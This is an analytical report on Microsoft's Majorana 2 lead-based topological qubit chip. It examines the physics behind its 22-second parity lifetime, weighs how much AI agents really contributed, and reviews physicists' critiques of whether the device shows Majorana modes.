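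A longer lifetime reduces some errors more than others. When the team read the aluminium tetron's Z value twice in succession, the readings disagreed 0.5% of the time. With a lifetime of 12.4 milliseconds, the chance of a flip within 50 microseconds is 0.4%, so flips probably caused most of these disagreements and instrument noise the rest. In lead the flips would almost vanish, but the noise would remain. The team could reduce the noise by averaging for longer, which the longer lifetime allows, but each operation would then be slower. The team gives no error rate for repeated readings of the lead device. Microsoft's phrase "1,000 times more reliable" therefore describes how long one wire keeps its parity, and nobody has yet measured a thousandfold drop in the errors of a working qubit.

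Error correction would be necessary in any case. If each wire's parity flipped once every 20 seconds on average, a machine with a million such wires would have a flip every 20 microseconds on average.

A parity lifetime of 22 seconds is very long compared with those of similar devices elsewhere. *Novel qubits in hybrid semiconductor-superconductor nanostructures* describes an experiment on a two-dot Kitaev chain in which the parity lasted just over a millisecond.

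### Why the parity flips less often

The team's explanation for the flips is radiation that leaks through the device's shielding and breaks electron pairs. Heat cannot explain the flips in either metal, because even aluminium's gap is 70 times the thermal energy at 50 millikelvin.

Breaking a pair creates two quasiparticles, each with at least the energy of the gap. A photon therefore needs at least 600 µeV (about 145 gigahertz) to break a pair in aluminium and 2,600 µeV (about 630 gigahertz) to break one in lead. Radiation between these two frequencies can create quasiparticles in aluminium but not in lead. This range matters in this kind of experiment because surfaces at about 4 kelvin, such as the warmer parts of the refrigerator, radiate most strongly near 235 gigahertz.

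The team's second reason is that electrons in lead interact more strongly with the vibrations of the crystal, so two quasiparticles can lose their energy and pair up again more quickly. Quasiparticles that form should therefore have less time to reach the end of a wire. The experiment does not show how much each of the two effects contributes. The team says the gallium antimonide and the antimony in the quantum well, which it added to enlarge the topological gap, had only a "subleading" influence on the number of stray quasiparticles.

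A different explanation has circulated more widely. Microsoft noted in its announcement that hospitals use lead to shield people from radiation, and said that a lead superconductor helps shield qubits from "cosmic disturbances". Live Science repeated the idea in *Microsoft's new quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor*. Davies and Allen (2026), in *A quantum leap for lead*, an article for a lead-industry body, called this shielding key to the chip's better performance.

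The technical paper does not give that explanation, and the physics is wrong. Hospital shielding stops X-rays because it is thick. A protective apron is typically equivalent to about half a millimetre of lead, 50,000 times the thickness of the film on the chip. The 10-nanometre film would stop practically no X-rays or cosmic rays. Lead's larger gap doesn't help much against a cosmic ray either, because the ray has enough energy to break enormous numbers of pairs in either metal. The gap does help against low-energy radiation, which still reaches the lead, but much of which is too weak to break the pairs there.

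Nayak gives yet another explanation in his post on the chip, attributing the longer lifetimes to "the larger topological gap made possible by using lead". Scientific American reported the company's claim in the same terms. Nayak's description in Constellation Research's *Microsoft rolls our Majorana 2 and bets new materials accelerate quantum computing* is closer to the technical paper. There he calls lead simply "a much larger gap superconductor".

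The gap of the lead film determines how easily radiation creates quasiparticles, while the topological gap determines how easily heat can disturb the Majorana modes once the wire is in the topological phase. In the introduction to *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device*, the team says that a large topological gap does not protect against quasiparticles far from equilibrium, the kind it holds responsible for the flips. Yet the team also presents the result as confirming "a central premise of topological quantum computing", that a larger excitation gap reduces errors. Because this wording is true of both gaps, readers could easily credit the topological gap with an improvement that the team's own analysis attributes to lead.

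If the topological gap were responsible for the 22-second parity lifetime, that lifetime would be evidence that the wire was in the topological phase. But fewer stray quasiparticles would lengthen the parity lifetime of any low-energy state in the wire, including an ordinary Andreev bound state. Long periods without quasiparticles do not require Majorana modes either. The team cites a 2022 experiment by Mannila and colleagues, reported in "A superconductor free of quasiparticles for seconds".

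## What the AI agents did for Majorana 2, and what they did not

Microsoft's team attributes the longer parity lifetime to lead, so if AI improved the qubits, it must have helped the team choose lead, make working devices from it or find the right settings for them. The feature article that Microsoft published with the chip gives the fullest account of the agents' work. It quotes Nayak and Zulfi Alam, the company's corporate vice-president for quantum, and describes five main uses of the agents, but reports a speed-up for only one.

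| Task | How people did it before | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Setting hundreds of parameters and measuring the device | By hand, taking weeks for each stage | "Orders of magnitude" |
| Searching nearly two decades of data | Each group knew only its own data | No figure |
| Sharing knowledge across specialisms | Interviewing colleagues or reading up | No figure |
| Finding an uncalibrated temperature sensor | Not stated | No figure |
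| Choosing how much impurity to add to a crystal | Repeated experiments | No figure |

Nayak says agentic AI "has permeated almost everything we do", but also that scientists can use it for "as little as pulling information together and summarizing it", or go further and ask it for a hypothesis. A team could use agents every day and still do most of the difficult work itself, so heavy use is weak evidence that the agents contributed much.

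### Tuning and measurement

Alam says that tuning a tetron takes a person weeks, and the measurements take weeks more. The team tried to automate the measurements a few years ago with earlier forms of machine learning, but couldn't make it work. The team later used Discovery to build an agent for the job, and Alam says the agent cut the cycle time by orders of magnitude.

In Alam's brief description, the agent runs continuously, adjusts many voltages in parallel and builds a three-dimensional map of the conditions in the device. It then looks for "the lowest point where everything sort of works". Alam doesn't say what is lowest at that point. It may be the energy splitting between even and odd parity, since *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device* describes the team's search for settings that minimize this splitting.

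That search is well suited to automation. The team varied the magnetic field and several voltages, then used fixed rules to reduce the resulting six-dimensional dataset to a two-dimensional map. Under one rule, a setting counted only if the signal was more than 2.5 times the noise. An ordinary program can apply such rules. An agent would be more useful between scans, when someone has to decide where to look next or work out why a signal has disappeared. The earlier machine learning may have failed at these decisions, but Microsoft has not explained why it failed or what the new agent does differently.

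The text of the technical paper does not mention AI agents or Discovery, although Alam and Nayak are among its more than 100 authors. The team says only that its radio-frequency tuning method is "amenable to automation and parallel execution across many qubits", so an agent, a conventional program or a person could have run the scans behind the published maps.

Microsoft also says AI's pattern recognition helped the team tell even parity from odd. But for the published lifetime of 22 seconds, the team sorted the readings with a Gaussian mixture model, a standard statistical method that here fits one bell curve to each of two groups of points. The figure therefore does not depend on a language model's judgement, and anyone with the recordings could recalculate it.

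"Orders of magnitude", in the plural, should mean a factor of at least 100. A factor of 100 would cut a three-week job to about five hours. Other groups have documented smaller speedups. The agent in Beijing was about six times as fast as an expert in a timed test, and the Oxford and Basel program took 34 hours, about a fifteenth of three weeks. Microsoft's factor could still be right, because a job that takes a person weeks includes nights, weekends and waiting for colleagues. But Microsoft gives no times for the agent and does not say how many devices it tuned.

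The comparison with a person also makes the agent look more unusual than it is. Alam is right that a human cannot adjust all the voltages in parallel, but conventional tuning programs can, and they can also run overnight. To find out what the language model adds, the team would have to compare its agent with a good conventional program on the same device.

Alam's figure may also include some time saved by the team's new measurement technique. Its radio-frequency method could tune many wires at once, and the electron injector lets the team check quickly whether a loop responds. Physicists developed both, and both save time whether a person or an AI agent operates the instruments.

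Later work by other groups makes Microsoft's account of automated measurement more plausible. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (2026), researchers gave an agent brief instructions and let it measure very thin molybdenum disulfide devices at low temperature. The agent determined how strongly an electron's motion affects its spin in a single layer and mapped the electronic phases of a double layer. Yet the researchers wrote in September 2026 that the literature still lacked multi-step measurements of this kind done entirely without human intervention. If Microsoft's agent could already do this in June, it was ahead of anything other groups had documented, which is a good reason to want more details from Microsoft.

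### Old data and shared knowledge

Microsoft's quantum programme has collected data for nearly two decades, in many formats and separate stores. Alam says agents can find correlations across this data that people cannot see, because no one person knows enough of it. This is a sensible use of a language model, which can read a laboratory note, a table of measurements and a fabrication record together. But Alam does not name any correlation that the agents found.

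Finding correlations is also easier than showing which ones matter. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 fabrication variables with the quality of the finished devices and flags any relationship that would arise by chance only 5% of the time. Even if none of the variables mattered, it would flag about 50. The team would have to test the promising ones by changing the process and making new devices. If one of those tests led to a better device, that would be much stronger evidence that the agents helped than the size of the archive is.

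The agent for sharing knowledge is meant to help researchers follow work outside their own specialties. Microsoft's quantum team includes physicists, mechanical engineers and process engineers in several countries, and a decision by one group often creates work for another. The change to lead, for example, meant that the people who tune the devices needed a stronger magnetic field. Nayak says agents help the team keep track of these connections, and Alam says they save people from having to interview specialists or read up on another subject.

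*Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (Rha, Chotrattanapituk and colleagues, 2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology system that uses stored knowledge in a similar way. It searches scientific literature, experimental protocols and earlier measurements, then passes the results to agents that plan experiments, deal with problems and interpret the data. The team used it to measure how current flows through tantalum phosphide, a material with unusual electronic properties, and to study a magnetic compound. The agents assessed the quality of incoming data and changed their plans accordingly. This supports the general idea, although a standard laboratory instrument is simpler to run than a programme with two decades of records.

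A knowledge agent can also spread mistakes, since people are most likely to consult it about subjects they don't know well. In Microsoft's flow-battery project, an agent reviewed a chemical recipe and missed that it started with the wrong material. A chemist would probably have caught this, but a physicist might not have. Alam says the quantum team's agent only offers guidance and that there is always a "scientist in the loop", but this protects the project only if the scientist knows enough to question the agent's answer.

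### The temperature sensor and the crystal recipe

Microsoft's most specific example is the temperature sensor. An agent combined knowledge of physics, the devices and the organisation to filter raw fabrication data, and found that readings from an uncalibrated sensor were causing trouble. Temperature matters a great deal in this work. Kanne and colleagues found that a thin lead film can break up into droplets as it warms.

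An uncalibrated sensor is easy to miss because its readings can be steady but all wrong by the same amount, so an alarm for unusual values would not go off. Finding the fault means comparing the readings with other evidence, such as a second instrument or the quality of the finished films. An agent with access to all these records could well notice the mismatch before a person did.

Microsoft has not said which machine the sensor was in, how wrong its readings were or how long the problem lasted, so it is unclear how much this discovery helped Majorana 2. If the fault had spoiled lead films for months, finding it may have mattered more to the qubits than anything else the agents did. If the fault affected a minor step, or if the team had already made the device it later measured, the discovery made little or no difference to the 22-second result.

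Alam's example of the crystal recipe is less closely tied to the chip. According to Microsoft, the team may add a small amount of another material to a crystal to keep its atoms in place, but too much disturbs the structure. The traditional way to find the right amount is to grow a sample, measure it, adjust the recipe and try again. With simulations, the team can calculate the likely result for many amounts and grow only the most promising version. Alam says that "ideally" a single experiment is then enough.

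Alam describes a way of working here but does not say that it produced any layer of Majorana 2. The closest match in the technical paper is the thin layer in which antimony replaces a fifth of the arsenic, although physicists would normally call this an alloy rather than an impurity. The team does not say how it chose that proportion.

The team used simulations for the chip and reports that the measured induced gap agrees with them. But physicists simulated semiconductors long before language models existed. An agent can set up more simulations and compare the results faster, but it does not make the physical model more accurate, so a single experiment is an optimistic target. In the flow-battery project, the model's predictions for two molecules were wrong by about 1.1 volts, and the chemists learned this only by making and measuring the molecules.

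### AI did not choose lead

According to Microsoft's own feature, the research on lead, which replaced aluminium, started well before agentic AI existed, although some news reports credited AI with the switch. Agents helped manage the new chip's manufacture, according to the feature, and Discovery now has a larger part in developing materials for future chips.

Earlier publications support this account. In its technical paper, Microsoft's team cites Kanne and colleagues' 2020 work on lead-coated wires and a 2019 experiment with tin, another alternative to aluminium. So researchers were already trying superconductors with larger gaps years before Microsoft announced Discovery in May 2025.

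Elsewhere, Microsoft describes a larger role for AI. Its product page describes the new stack of materials as "designed with Agentic AI", and a caption in Nayak's blog post calls it "designed with AI". Constellation Research reported that Nayak, at a press briefing, described the changes to the semiconductor and the superconductor as "very much driven by simulations and agentic AI".

These statements could be compatible with the feature if "designed" refers to details that the team worked out after choosing lead, such as the thickness of a layer or the share of antimony. This is hard to check. In the blog post, Nayak writes that the team overcame many challenges "with the assistance of AI" and refers readers to the technical paper for how it designed and fabricated the chip. The paper describes the materials and the measurements but doesn't mention AI.

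The claim became stronger as news outlets repeated it. In the Reuters story *Microsoft reveals new quantum chip made with AI*, Nellis paraphrased Jason Zander as saying that AI tools Microsoft had developed for materials science helped it switch to lead. The story does not name the tools, so they may not be the Discovery agents. Two days later, Maine Mirror's *Microsoft unveils AI-designed quantum chip, eyes 2029 debut* reported Zander as saying that AI tools had made the switch possible. This wording implies that the switch depended on AI, but the article otherwise closely resembles the Reuters story and contains no new reporting on the point.

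The Next Web's *Microsoft used agentic AI to make its quantum chip 1,000 times more reliable* makes a similar change. It presents Alam's general remarks about simulating recipes as work the agents had already done for Majorana 2, and its headline credits agentic AI with the thousandfold improvement. Computer Weekly likewise says Discovery enabled Microsoft to improve the quality of its qubits. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Powered Quantum* is more careful. It attributes part of the progress to materials science and engineering, and describes the greater use of AI for materials as still to come. All of these articles rely on Microsoft's statements, so they add no independent evidence.

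### Could agents have solved the manufacturing problem?

After choosing lead, the team still had to build a chip with it. Zander told Nellis that the breakthrough was finding a way to stop the lead from washing away during manufacturing. Chipmakers clean and shape wafers with water and water-based chemicals, and Zander said that lead dissolves in water. The film is only 10 nanometres thick, so even a small loss matters.

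If an agent found the solution, AI would deserve a large share of the credit for the improved qubits, since a lead device could not be made without it. Nayak came close to claiming this at the briefing by saying that simulations and agentic AI "enabled" the development of the fabrication process. But Zander's explanation was "we figured it out", and the quoted words don't mention AI. The weakest claim, in the feature, is that agents helped to "manage" manufacturing, which could mean anything from suggesting a new process step to keeping track of wafers.

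The technical paper doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't explain how the team protected the lead film. Microsoft has good commercial reasons to keep such a process secret, but it could still say whether an agent proposed the crucial step without revealing the step itself.

The timing suggests that Microsoft's quantum team began using the agents late in the project. Microsoft says it took years to overcome the drawbacks of lead, and customers first got access to Discovery about a year before the chip's launch. The quantum team may have had earlier versions, and a late contribution can still be decisive. But much of the work on lead must have come before the agents, and Microsoft has not identified a problem that the engineers could not solve without them.

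### How much of the thousandfold gain is due to AI

There is almost no public evidence that the agents improved the qubits themselves, though they may have helped the team produce them sooner. The team attributes the 1,000-fold gain in parity lifetime to using lead instead of aluminium, and it has a physical explanation for why lead should help. If the team had eventually built and tuned the same device by hand, the parity would presumably have lasted just as long, in which case AI deserves some credit for when the result arrived but none for the gain itself.

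Better tuning by an agent is very unlikely to account for the gain. In the Beijing experiment, the qubits did not last noticeably longer with the agent's settings than with the expert's. The parity lifetime depends on how many stray quasiparticles reach the wire, and it's hard to see how better voltages could reduce their number a thousandfold. Tuning was necessary to measure the lifetime, but a person could in principle have found the same settings.

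The case for a real contribution is much stronger when it comes to speed. Each generation of devices teaches the team something about how to make the next one, so shorter cycles should lead to better devices sooner. How much sooner depends on the share of each cycle that the agents speed up. If tuning and measurement originally take up a fraction $f$ of the cycle and agents make them $s$ times as fast, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

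$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

A speed-up of "orders of magnitude" in one stage can be a modest one overall. Suppose a cycle lasts 18 weeks, including six for tuning and measurement. If agents did that work 100 times as fast, the cycle would still take just over 12 weeks, because the team would have to design, grow and fabricate the devices as before. The team would complete about four cycles a year instead of three. These durations are only an illustration, since Microsoft has not published its own.

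The benefit could be larger if the agents let the team test more devices in each cycle. Fabrication can produce many devices at once, but if people need weeks to tune each one, most may never be tested. If one device in ten works, a team that tests five has a 41% chance of finding at least one that works, while a team that tests 50 has a more than 99% chance. Testing 50 also gives the team a much better idea of which recipe produces good devices most often. The agents did not choose lead, but they may have helped the team learn sooner which version of the lead device was worth pursuing. This is probably the best argument that they helped with the materials.

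If this happened, the results from all those other devices should exist, but the published lifetime comes from one wire. Henry Legg made a related criticism in Scientific American's *Microsoft’s new quantum computer chip has a fundamental problem*, saying that an amazing result in one device can be "just some random artifact" and that Microsoft needs to show many devices. Faster testing makes this more important, because a good result from the only device a team tested is more impressive than the best result out of 50. Readers can't tell where Majorana 2 falls between these cases unless Microsoft says how many devices it tried.

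### What evidence would show the agents' contribution

The simplest useful evidence would be a table of cycle times. For each device, Microsoft could report when the team started tuning it, when it was ready to measure, how many hours people spent on it and whether it worked. If tuning times fell sharply when the team introduced the agent, that would support Alam's claim, but the table would also have to show when the team adopted the radio-frequency method and the injector, so that their effect wasn't credited to the agent.

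A direct comparison would be better. The team could randomly assign similar devices from one wafer to the agent, a conventional program or an experienced person, all using the same instruments, and compare the time taken, the success rate and the resulting parity lifetimes. Comparing the person with the conventional program would show the benefit of automation, and comparing the program with the agent would show what the language model adds.

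For the sensor, the archive and the fabrication process, logs of the agents' suggestions would be more useful than timings. Scientists made the decisions, so the agents' contribution consists of the suggestions that people accepted and would otherwise have thought of later or not at all. A log of every suggestion, including the bad ones, would show how often the agents were right, which a few successes chosen afterwards cannot show.

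Gomez and colleagues have shown that researchers can publish this kind of record. For their tests of an agent on graphene devices, they deposited the raw measurements, the measurement notebooks, full transcripts of what the agent did, their preregistered plans and the experts' grading. Anthropic, which makes the models they tested, supported the work with an award. They state that the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and outsiders can check the records.

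Microsoft should be able to produce similar records if its quantum team used Discovery as the company recommends. Its launch announcement for the platform says research workflows need to "remain reproducible" and their outputs "must be reviewable". The announcement describes the work of ten outside organisations, but not the quantum team's. Executives told Nellis that trade secrets prevent the company from releasing all its data on the chip. That is a fair reason to withhold the recipe for the lead film, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of hours an agent needed to tune a wire.

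Microsoft also has a commercial reason to describe the agents' part generously, because a successful chip advertises its Discovery platform. The company made the platform generally available on the day it presented Majorana 2, and told potential customers in the feature that they could use the same agentic AI expertise as its quantum team. Alam and Nayak are in a position to know what the agents did, and Microsoft's interest doesn't make their accounts false, but the people judging the agents' contribution work for the company that sells them.

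## June 2026 onwards: do the measurements show a topological qubit?

Within hours of Majorana 2's launch, several physicists said that the new data did not answer their basic objections, according to PostQuantum. PostQuantum itself called the materials work "real and measurable". An unsigned report on the website Puresource News quotes Henry Legg as saying that "nothing in the presented data proves the existence of a topological qubit". It also quotes Kartiek Agarwal, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, who called the results "fantastic progress". Legg and Agarwal could both be right, because lead may have made the wires much better even if they contain no Majorana zero modes.

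### The missing X measurement

The 22 seconds in the technical paper is a Z lifetime. If only a tetron's Z value could be stored and read, the tetron would be an ordinary bit that stores "even" or "odd". To show that it is a qubit, the team also has to measure X and show that X and Z readings disturb each other as a qubit's should. In *The Majorana 2 quantum processor*, Nayak nevertheless gives 20 seconds as the average qubit lifetime.

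Microsoft's best answer is that it has measured X before. Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft’s new topological quantum chip* reported that Nayak presented an X measurement in a 2025 talk. The team's paper on the aluminium tetron followed that July. The new chip has the junctions for an X loop, and the team says such measurements "can be performed similarly". But an X measurement uses modes on both wires of a tetron, so both wires have to work at the same magnetic field, and the team has reported tuning only one wire.

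The X lifetime in aluminium was 14.5 microseconds. In *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device*, the team suggests that it could be more than ten times longer in lead. There is a slip in the argument for this estimate. The team writes that the X switching time "scales as $E_M^2$", where $E_M$ is the energy splitting from overlapping Majorana modes. By that rule, a smaller splitting would shorten the X lifetime. The argument needs the inverse:

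$$\tau_X \propto \frac{1}{E_M^2}$$

This also agrees with the team's 2025 model, in which the rate of X flips grows as the square of the splitting. The splitting falls exponentially with wire length, so the inverse rule roughly indicates how much the devices would have to improve. The table gives wire length in fading lengths, the distance over which the tails of the modes fade.

| X lifetime | Chance of an X flip in one microsecond | Reduction in splitting | Extra wire length that would achieve it |
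|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5 microseconds (aluminium, 2025) | 1 in 15 | – | – |
| 145 microseconds (tenfold gain) | 1 in 145 | 3.2 times | 1.2 fading lengths |
| 1 millisecond | 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 times | 2.1 fading lengths |
| 22 seconds (same as Z) | 1 in 22 million | 1,200 times | 7.1 fading lengths |

If the X lifetime grew tenfold, it would still be about 150,000 times shorter than the Z lifetime, and X flips alone would cause about seven times as many errors as designers of quantum computers typically assume. To reach one error in 1,000, the X lifetime would have to be about 70 times as long as in aluminium.

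It is also uncertain whether the larger topological gap is enough for a tenfold gain in the X lifetime. In a perfectly clean wire, the fading length is inversely proportional to the gap, so an increase from 30 to 70 µeV would make it 2.3 times shorter if nothing else changed. The X lifetime would then grow only 2.6 times for a wire that was one fading length long in aluminium, tenfold for a wire of 1.5 fading lengths, and 38-fold for one of two. The aluminium wires were only a little longer than one fading length, so the team's estimate is possible but somewhat optimistic. The team notes that the relation is more complicated in a wire with disorder.

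The thousandfold gain in the Z lifetime hardly helps the X lifetime. In the aluminium tetron, X flips were about 850 times as frequent as Z flips. If stray quasiparticles disturb both about equally often, they caused only about one in 850 of the X flips, and removing all the quasiparticles would have made the X lifetime about 0.1% longer. These quasiparticles probably "no longer limit qubit operations" in lead, as the team says, but they weren't the main limit in aluminium either.

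### A long parity lifetime without Majorana modes

The 22-second parity lifetime is not strong evidence for Majorana modes on its own, because a device that isn't topological can keep its parity that long. In *1 minute parity lifetime of a NbTiN Cooper-pair transistor*, van Woerkom, Geresdi and Kouwenhoven (2015) measured 49 seconds in an ordinary superconducting device with no semiconductor wire and no Majorana modes.

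Their transistor was an island of niobium titanium nitride, 250 by 450 nanometres, between two aluminium contacts. Electron pairs can cross such an island without resistance up to a current limit that is higher for one parity than for the other. The experimenters raised the current very slowly and noted when a voltage appeared. If the parity flipped during the ramp, the device could not reach the higher limit. The number of ramps that reached it fell exponentially with time, which gave the lifetime of 49 seconds at 12 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero.

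A second method, in which the experimenters picked out a known parity, waited and then checked it, gave 15 seconds for the same device. The true figure is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, but even the lower value is close to Microsoft's. The first method gave 94 seconds with a weak magnetic field at right angles to the device. The experimenters think the field helped the wide parts of the contacts trap stray quasiparticles.

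They explain the lifetime $\tau_p$ with this formula:

$$\frac{1}{\tau_p} = \frac{2n_{\rm qp}}{e^2 R_N \rho_{\rm Al}} \cdot \frac{\rho_{\rm subgap}}{\rho_{\rm NbTiN}}$$

Here $n_{\rm qp}$ is the density of quasiparticles in the aluminium contacts, $e$ is the charge of an electron and $R_N$ is the device's resistance when it is not superconducting. $\rho_{\rm Al}$ and $\rho_{\rm NbTiN}$ are the densities of available electron states in the two metals, and $\rho_{\rm subgap}$ is the density of unwanted states inside the island's gap. All of these are ordinary material properties. The parity lasts longer if there are fewer quasiparticles or fewer states for them to occupy, and Microsoft's team also attributes its result to a shortage of quasiparticles in lead.

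van Woerkom and colleagues also tested a similar transistor without an inner radiation shield or metal traps for quasiparticles. Its parity lasted only 9.5 milliseconds, about 5,000 times less. The two islands differed slightly in size and in their barriers, so the shield and traps may not account for the whole difference. Still, it is larger than the gain Microsoft reports from replacing aluminium with lead. Microsoft's set-up for lead was similar to its earlier ones, so a hidden improvement of this size is unlikely, but only a new aluminium tetron in the same set-up could rule it out.

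The magnetic field is the strongest point in Microsoft's favour. The 2015 device lost most of its parity lifetime in a field parallel to its surface, and van Woerkom and colleagues report only that the lifetime stayed above 10 milliseconds up to 0.15 tesla. Microsoft recorded its main tuning data for the lead wire at 3.8 tesla, about 25 times as strong, where a parity lifetime of 22 seconds is much harder to achieve. But Kanne and colleagues had already shown that lead tolerates strong fields whether or not a wire is topological. The stronger field therefore makes the new result more impressive as materials science without making it evidence for Majorana modes.

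Microsoft helped to fund the 2015 experiment, and David van Woerkom also co-wrote the 2026 paper. The company therefore had good reason to know that long lifetimes do not require a topological phase.

### Could an ordinary state produce the same signals?

A quantum dot can also read the even or odd parity of an Andreev bound state, the ordinary kind of low-energy state. The team's model of its tuning measurement describes a single state that may be "part of a trivial or topological phase", where "trivial" means ordinary.

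The model also offers a way to tell the two apart. Mathematically, any such state has two halves, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. In a topological wire they are at opposite ends, while in an Andreev state they can be in the same place. A dot at one end connects to the near half with strength $t_R$ and to the far half with strength $\tilde t_R$. The combined strength depends on the parity $P$, which is $+1$ or $-1$:

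$$t_P = t_R + iP\,\tilde t_R$$

Deep in the topological phase, the far half is out of the dot's reach. Then $\tilde t_R$ is zero and $t_P$ is the same for both parities. For an Andreev state, the two values of $t_P$ can be quite different, and this changes the peak in the dot's signal. From the team's formula for the signal, the height of the peak is

$$C_{\rm peak} \propto \frac{1}{|t_P|}\tanh\left(\frac{|t_P|}{k_BT}\right)$$

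If the dot connects twice as strongly to the first half of the state as to the second, then in the most favourable case $|t_P|$ is three times as large for one parity as for the other, and one peak can be up to three times as tall as the other. If both connections are weak compared with the thermal energy $k_BT$, the peaks have nearly the same height but still differ in width.

The team says the shape of the peaks can "in principle" reveal more about the state, but it uses only their positions, to calculate the splitting. It recorded the signal for both parities at both ends of the wire, so it may already have the data to compare the peaks' heights and widths. If the two peaks at each end had the same shape, that would be evidence against a single Andreev state, though two unrelated ordinary states, one at each end, could give the same result.

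The measurements at the two ends of the wire narrow the possibilities. At some settings, adding an electron at one end shifts the peak at the other, which is good evidence that the two ends share a state. According to Puresource News, Agarwal said the new method probes the nonlocal properties of Majorana modes, which supports the view that they are real.

At the settings the team prefers for a qubit, the shift is too small to detect. Either two well-separated Majorana modes or two unrelated ordinary states would explain this. The parity measurement helps distinguish between them. In its April 2025 response to Legg, the team argued that this kind of signal needs a state connecting both ends of the loop, which two unrelated states would not normally provide. The team chose the wire voltage for the parity measurement to match the region of small splitting, apart from minor drift, so the two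 results probably describe the same state.

An ordinary state could pass both tests if it stretched along the whole wire and happened to lie very close to zero energy. The team considers this unlikely because it would require exactly the right settings, while the low-energy region it measured covers a range of voltages and fields. On the separate test wire, peaks stayed at zero voltage over more than half a tesla. Even a free electron's spin energy changes by 29 µeV over that range, so an ordinary state that only crossed zero energy should have moved away noticeably.

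But Legg cites earlier theoretical studies of ordinary states that stay near zero energy where the electric potential changes gradually, and of others that imitate the closing and reopening of the gap. Legg co-wrote one of these studies. How often such states occur in a real lead wire depends on the wire's disorder. The team used simulations to estimate how often the Topological Gap Protocol is wrong, but it gives no such estimate for the new tuning method. Without one, the two-ended tests are reasonable evidence for a low-energy state that extends along the wire, and weaker evidence that the state is topological.

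### Legg's critique in Nature and Microsoft's reply

On 24 June, three weeks after the launch, Nature published Legg's critique of Microsoft's earlier parity experiment with a reply from the company. Howlett (2026) reported on the exchange for Scientific American in *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up*. Howlett dates the criticised Nature paper to June 2026, but the paper appeared in February 2025 and describes single aluminium wires. The critique therefore does not address Majorana 2's data, although some of it applies to the methods the team used again in lead devices.

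Legg's main claim is that the aluminium wires may not have had a proper energy gap where the team read their parity. One reason is the way the Topological Gap Protocol treats non-local conductance, the signal from electrons that travel the whole length of a wire. The protocol keeps only the part that changes sign when the voltage does:

$$G_{\rm anti}(V) = \frac{G(V) - G(-V)}{2}$$

If the conductance is the same at $V$ and $-V$, its antisymmetric part is zero. The protocol could therefore indicate a gap even when electrons cross the wire at low energy, which a gap should prevent. Legg finds considerable symmetric conductance at low voltage in the data. The team replies that it uses the antisymmetric part because imperfections in the measuring circuit affect it less, and that a symmetric signal can also occur in a wire with a gap, for instance if the coupling at the contacts varies with voltage.

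Microsoft's plot of the gap closing and reopening in the test wire made with lead also shows only the antisymmetric part of the non-local conductance, so readers can't tell whether there was a symmetric signal at low energy too. The team could easily answer this by showing both parts.

Legg also argues that accidental quantum dots may have formed in the aluminium wires. During peer review, the team had told the referees that it saw no sign of such dots, which would typically break a symmetry between electrons and holes. Under that symmetry, the local conductance of a wire with a gap should be equal at positive and negative voltages, but Legg found that it often isn't. In some places the local conductance is negative, meaning that the current falls as the voltage rises, which can also be a sign of a dot. The team answers that the symmetry rules hold only under idealised conditions, and that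 negative conductance shows only that electrons pass more easily at some energies than at others.

These answers show only that the odd features may be harmless. Legg's evidence has a similar weakness, because features consistent with quantum dots or a missing gap do not prove either. Still, Legg has shown that the conductance data cannot establish a clean topological phase in the aluminium wires. Microsoft's stronger argument comes from the parity signal. A wire with no gap already contains many low-energy excitations, so one extra quasiparticle should make little difference, yet the aluminium devices responded clearly when quasiparticles arrived.

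The experiment on the lead-based device strengthens this argument considerably. According to Howlett, Legg argues that the supposed topological qubit might just be noise. In the lead-based device, however, the signal jumped in step with the electrons that the team injected. These jumps came and went as the magnetic flux through the loop changed, whereas they should have appeared at every flux value if the pulses had disturbed the instrument directly. Noise is therefore a poor explanation for the signal in this device, but an Andreev state remains possible.

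Microsoft's team describes the Topological Gap Protocol inconsistently. In its reply in Nature, it says the protocol "served solely as a practical tuning tool" in the aluminium experiment. In the lead paper, dated less than three weeks earlier, it says the protocol "identifies the topological phase with high fidelity" and presents the test wire's results as hallmark signs of that phase. If the protocol is only a tuning tool, the team loses one of its main arguments that the lead wires are topological, but if it is evidence for the phase, Legg's criticisms of how it works are relevant to Majorana 2 as well.

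Sergey Frolov, who helped to expose the problems behind the 2021 retraction, told Howlett that Legg's critique makes it "painfully apparent" that the February 2025 paper has no scientific value and probably needs to be retracted. His judgment goes further than the evidence in the exchange. The team acknowledged a coding error and released corrected maps, but Legg did not dispute the recorded parity signal, only its cause, and a wrong interpretation would not by itself make the measurement worthless.

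Nayak told Howlett that "we stand by our results and our roadmap" and pointed out that Nature had accepted the team's rebuttal. Nayak also said that DARPA's experts had evaluated both public and proprietary results. Unpublished data may therefore answer some of the objections, but physicists outside that review cannot use those data to judge Majorana 2.

### One wire on one chip

Legg's complaint in Scientific American that the lead data come from a single device is the hardest to answer with the published results, because even more recordings of one wire cannot show how another will behave. Legg's description of the data as a handful of instances understates how well the team measured that device, since 324 intervals between flips are enough to determine the wire's lifetime to within about 5%. The response to the team's pulses also makes it unlikely that the parity signal was an accident.

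One success establishes little about how many lead wires have such a long lifetime. If only 5% did, a team that tested one at random would still have a 5% chance of choosing a good one, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt shows only that at least 5% of wires work. Five successes in five attempts would raise this lower bound to 55%, and 20 in 20 would raise it to 86%. Even the 5% figure assumes that the team picked the wire before knowing how well it would perform.

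Some of Microsoft's evidence about the material comes from other samples, including the 14 wires in the disorder test. These results support the claim that the lead material is good, but they don't show how often a tetron made from it keeps its parity for 22 seconds. In the February 2025 experiment, the team repeated its measurement on a second device, and repeating the new measurement on a second lead device would be a useful first step.

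Legg also told Scientific American that the new paper would never pass peer review if it came from another group or a doctoral student. Frolov pointed out that Microsoft's previous paper of this kind, on the aluminium tetron, was still unpublished after almost a year, and inferred that leading journals had probably rejected it. The delay is weak evidence of rejection, because Nature took about 13 months to accept Legg's critique, even though the critique is much shorter than a full experimental paper.

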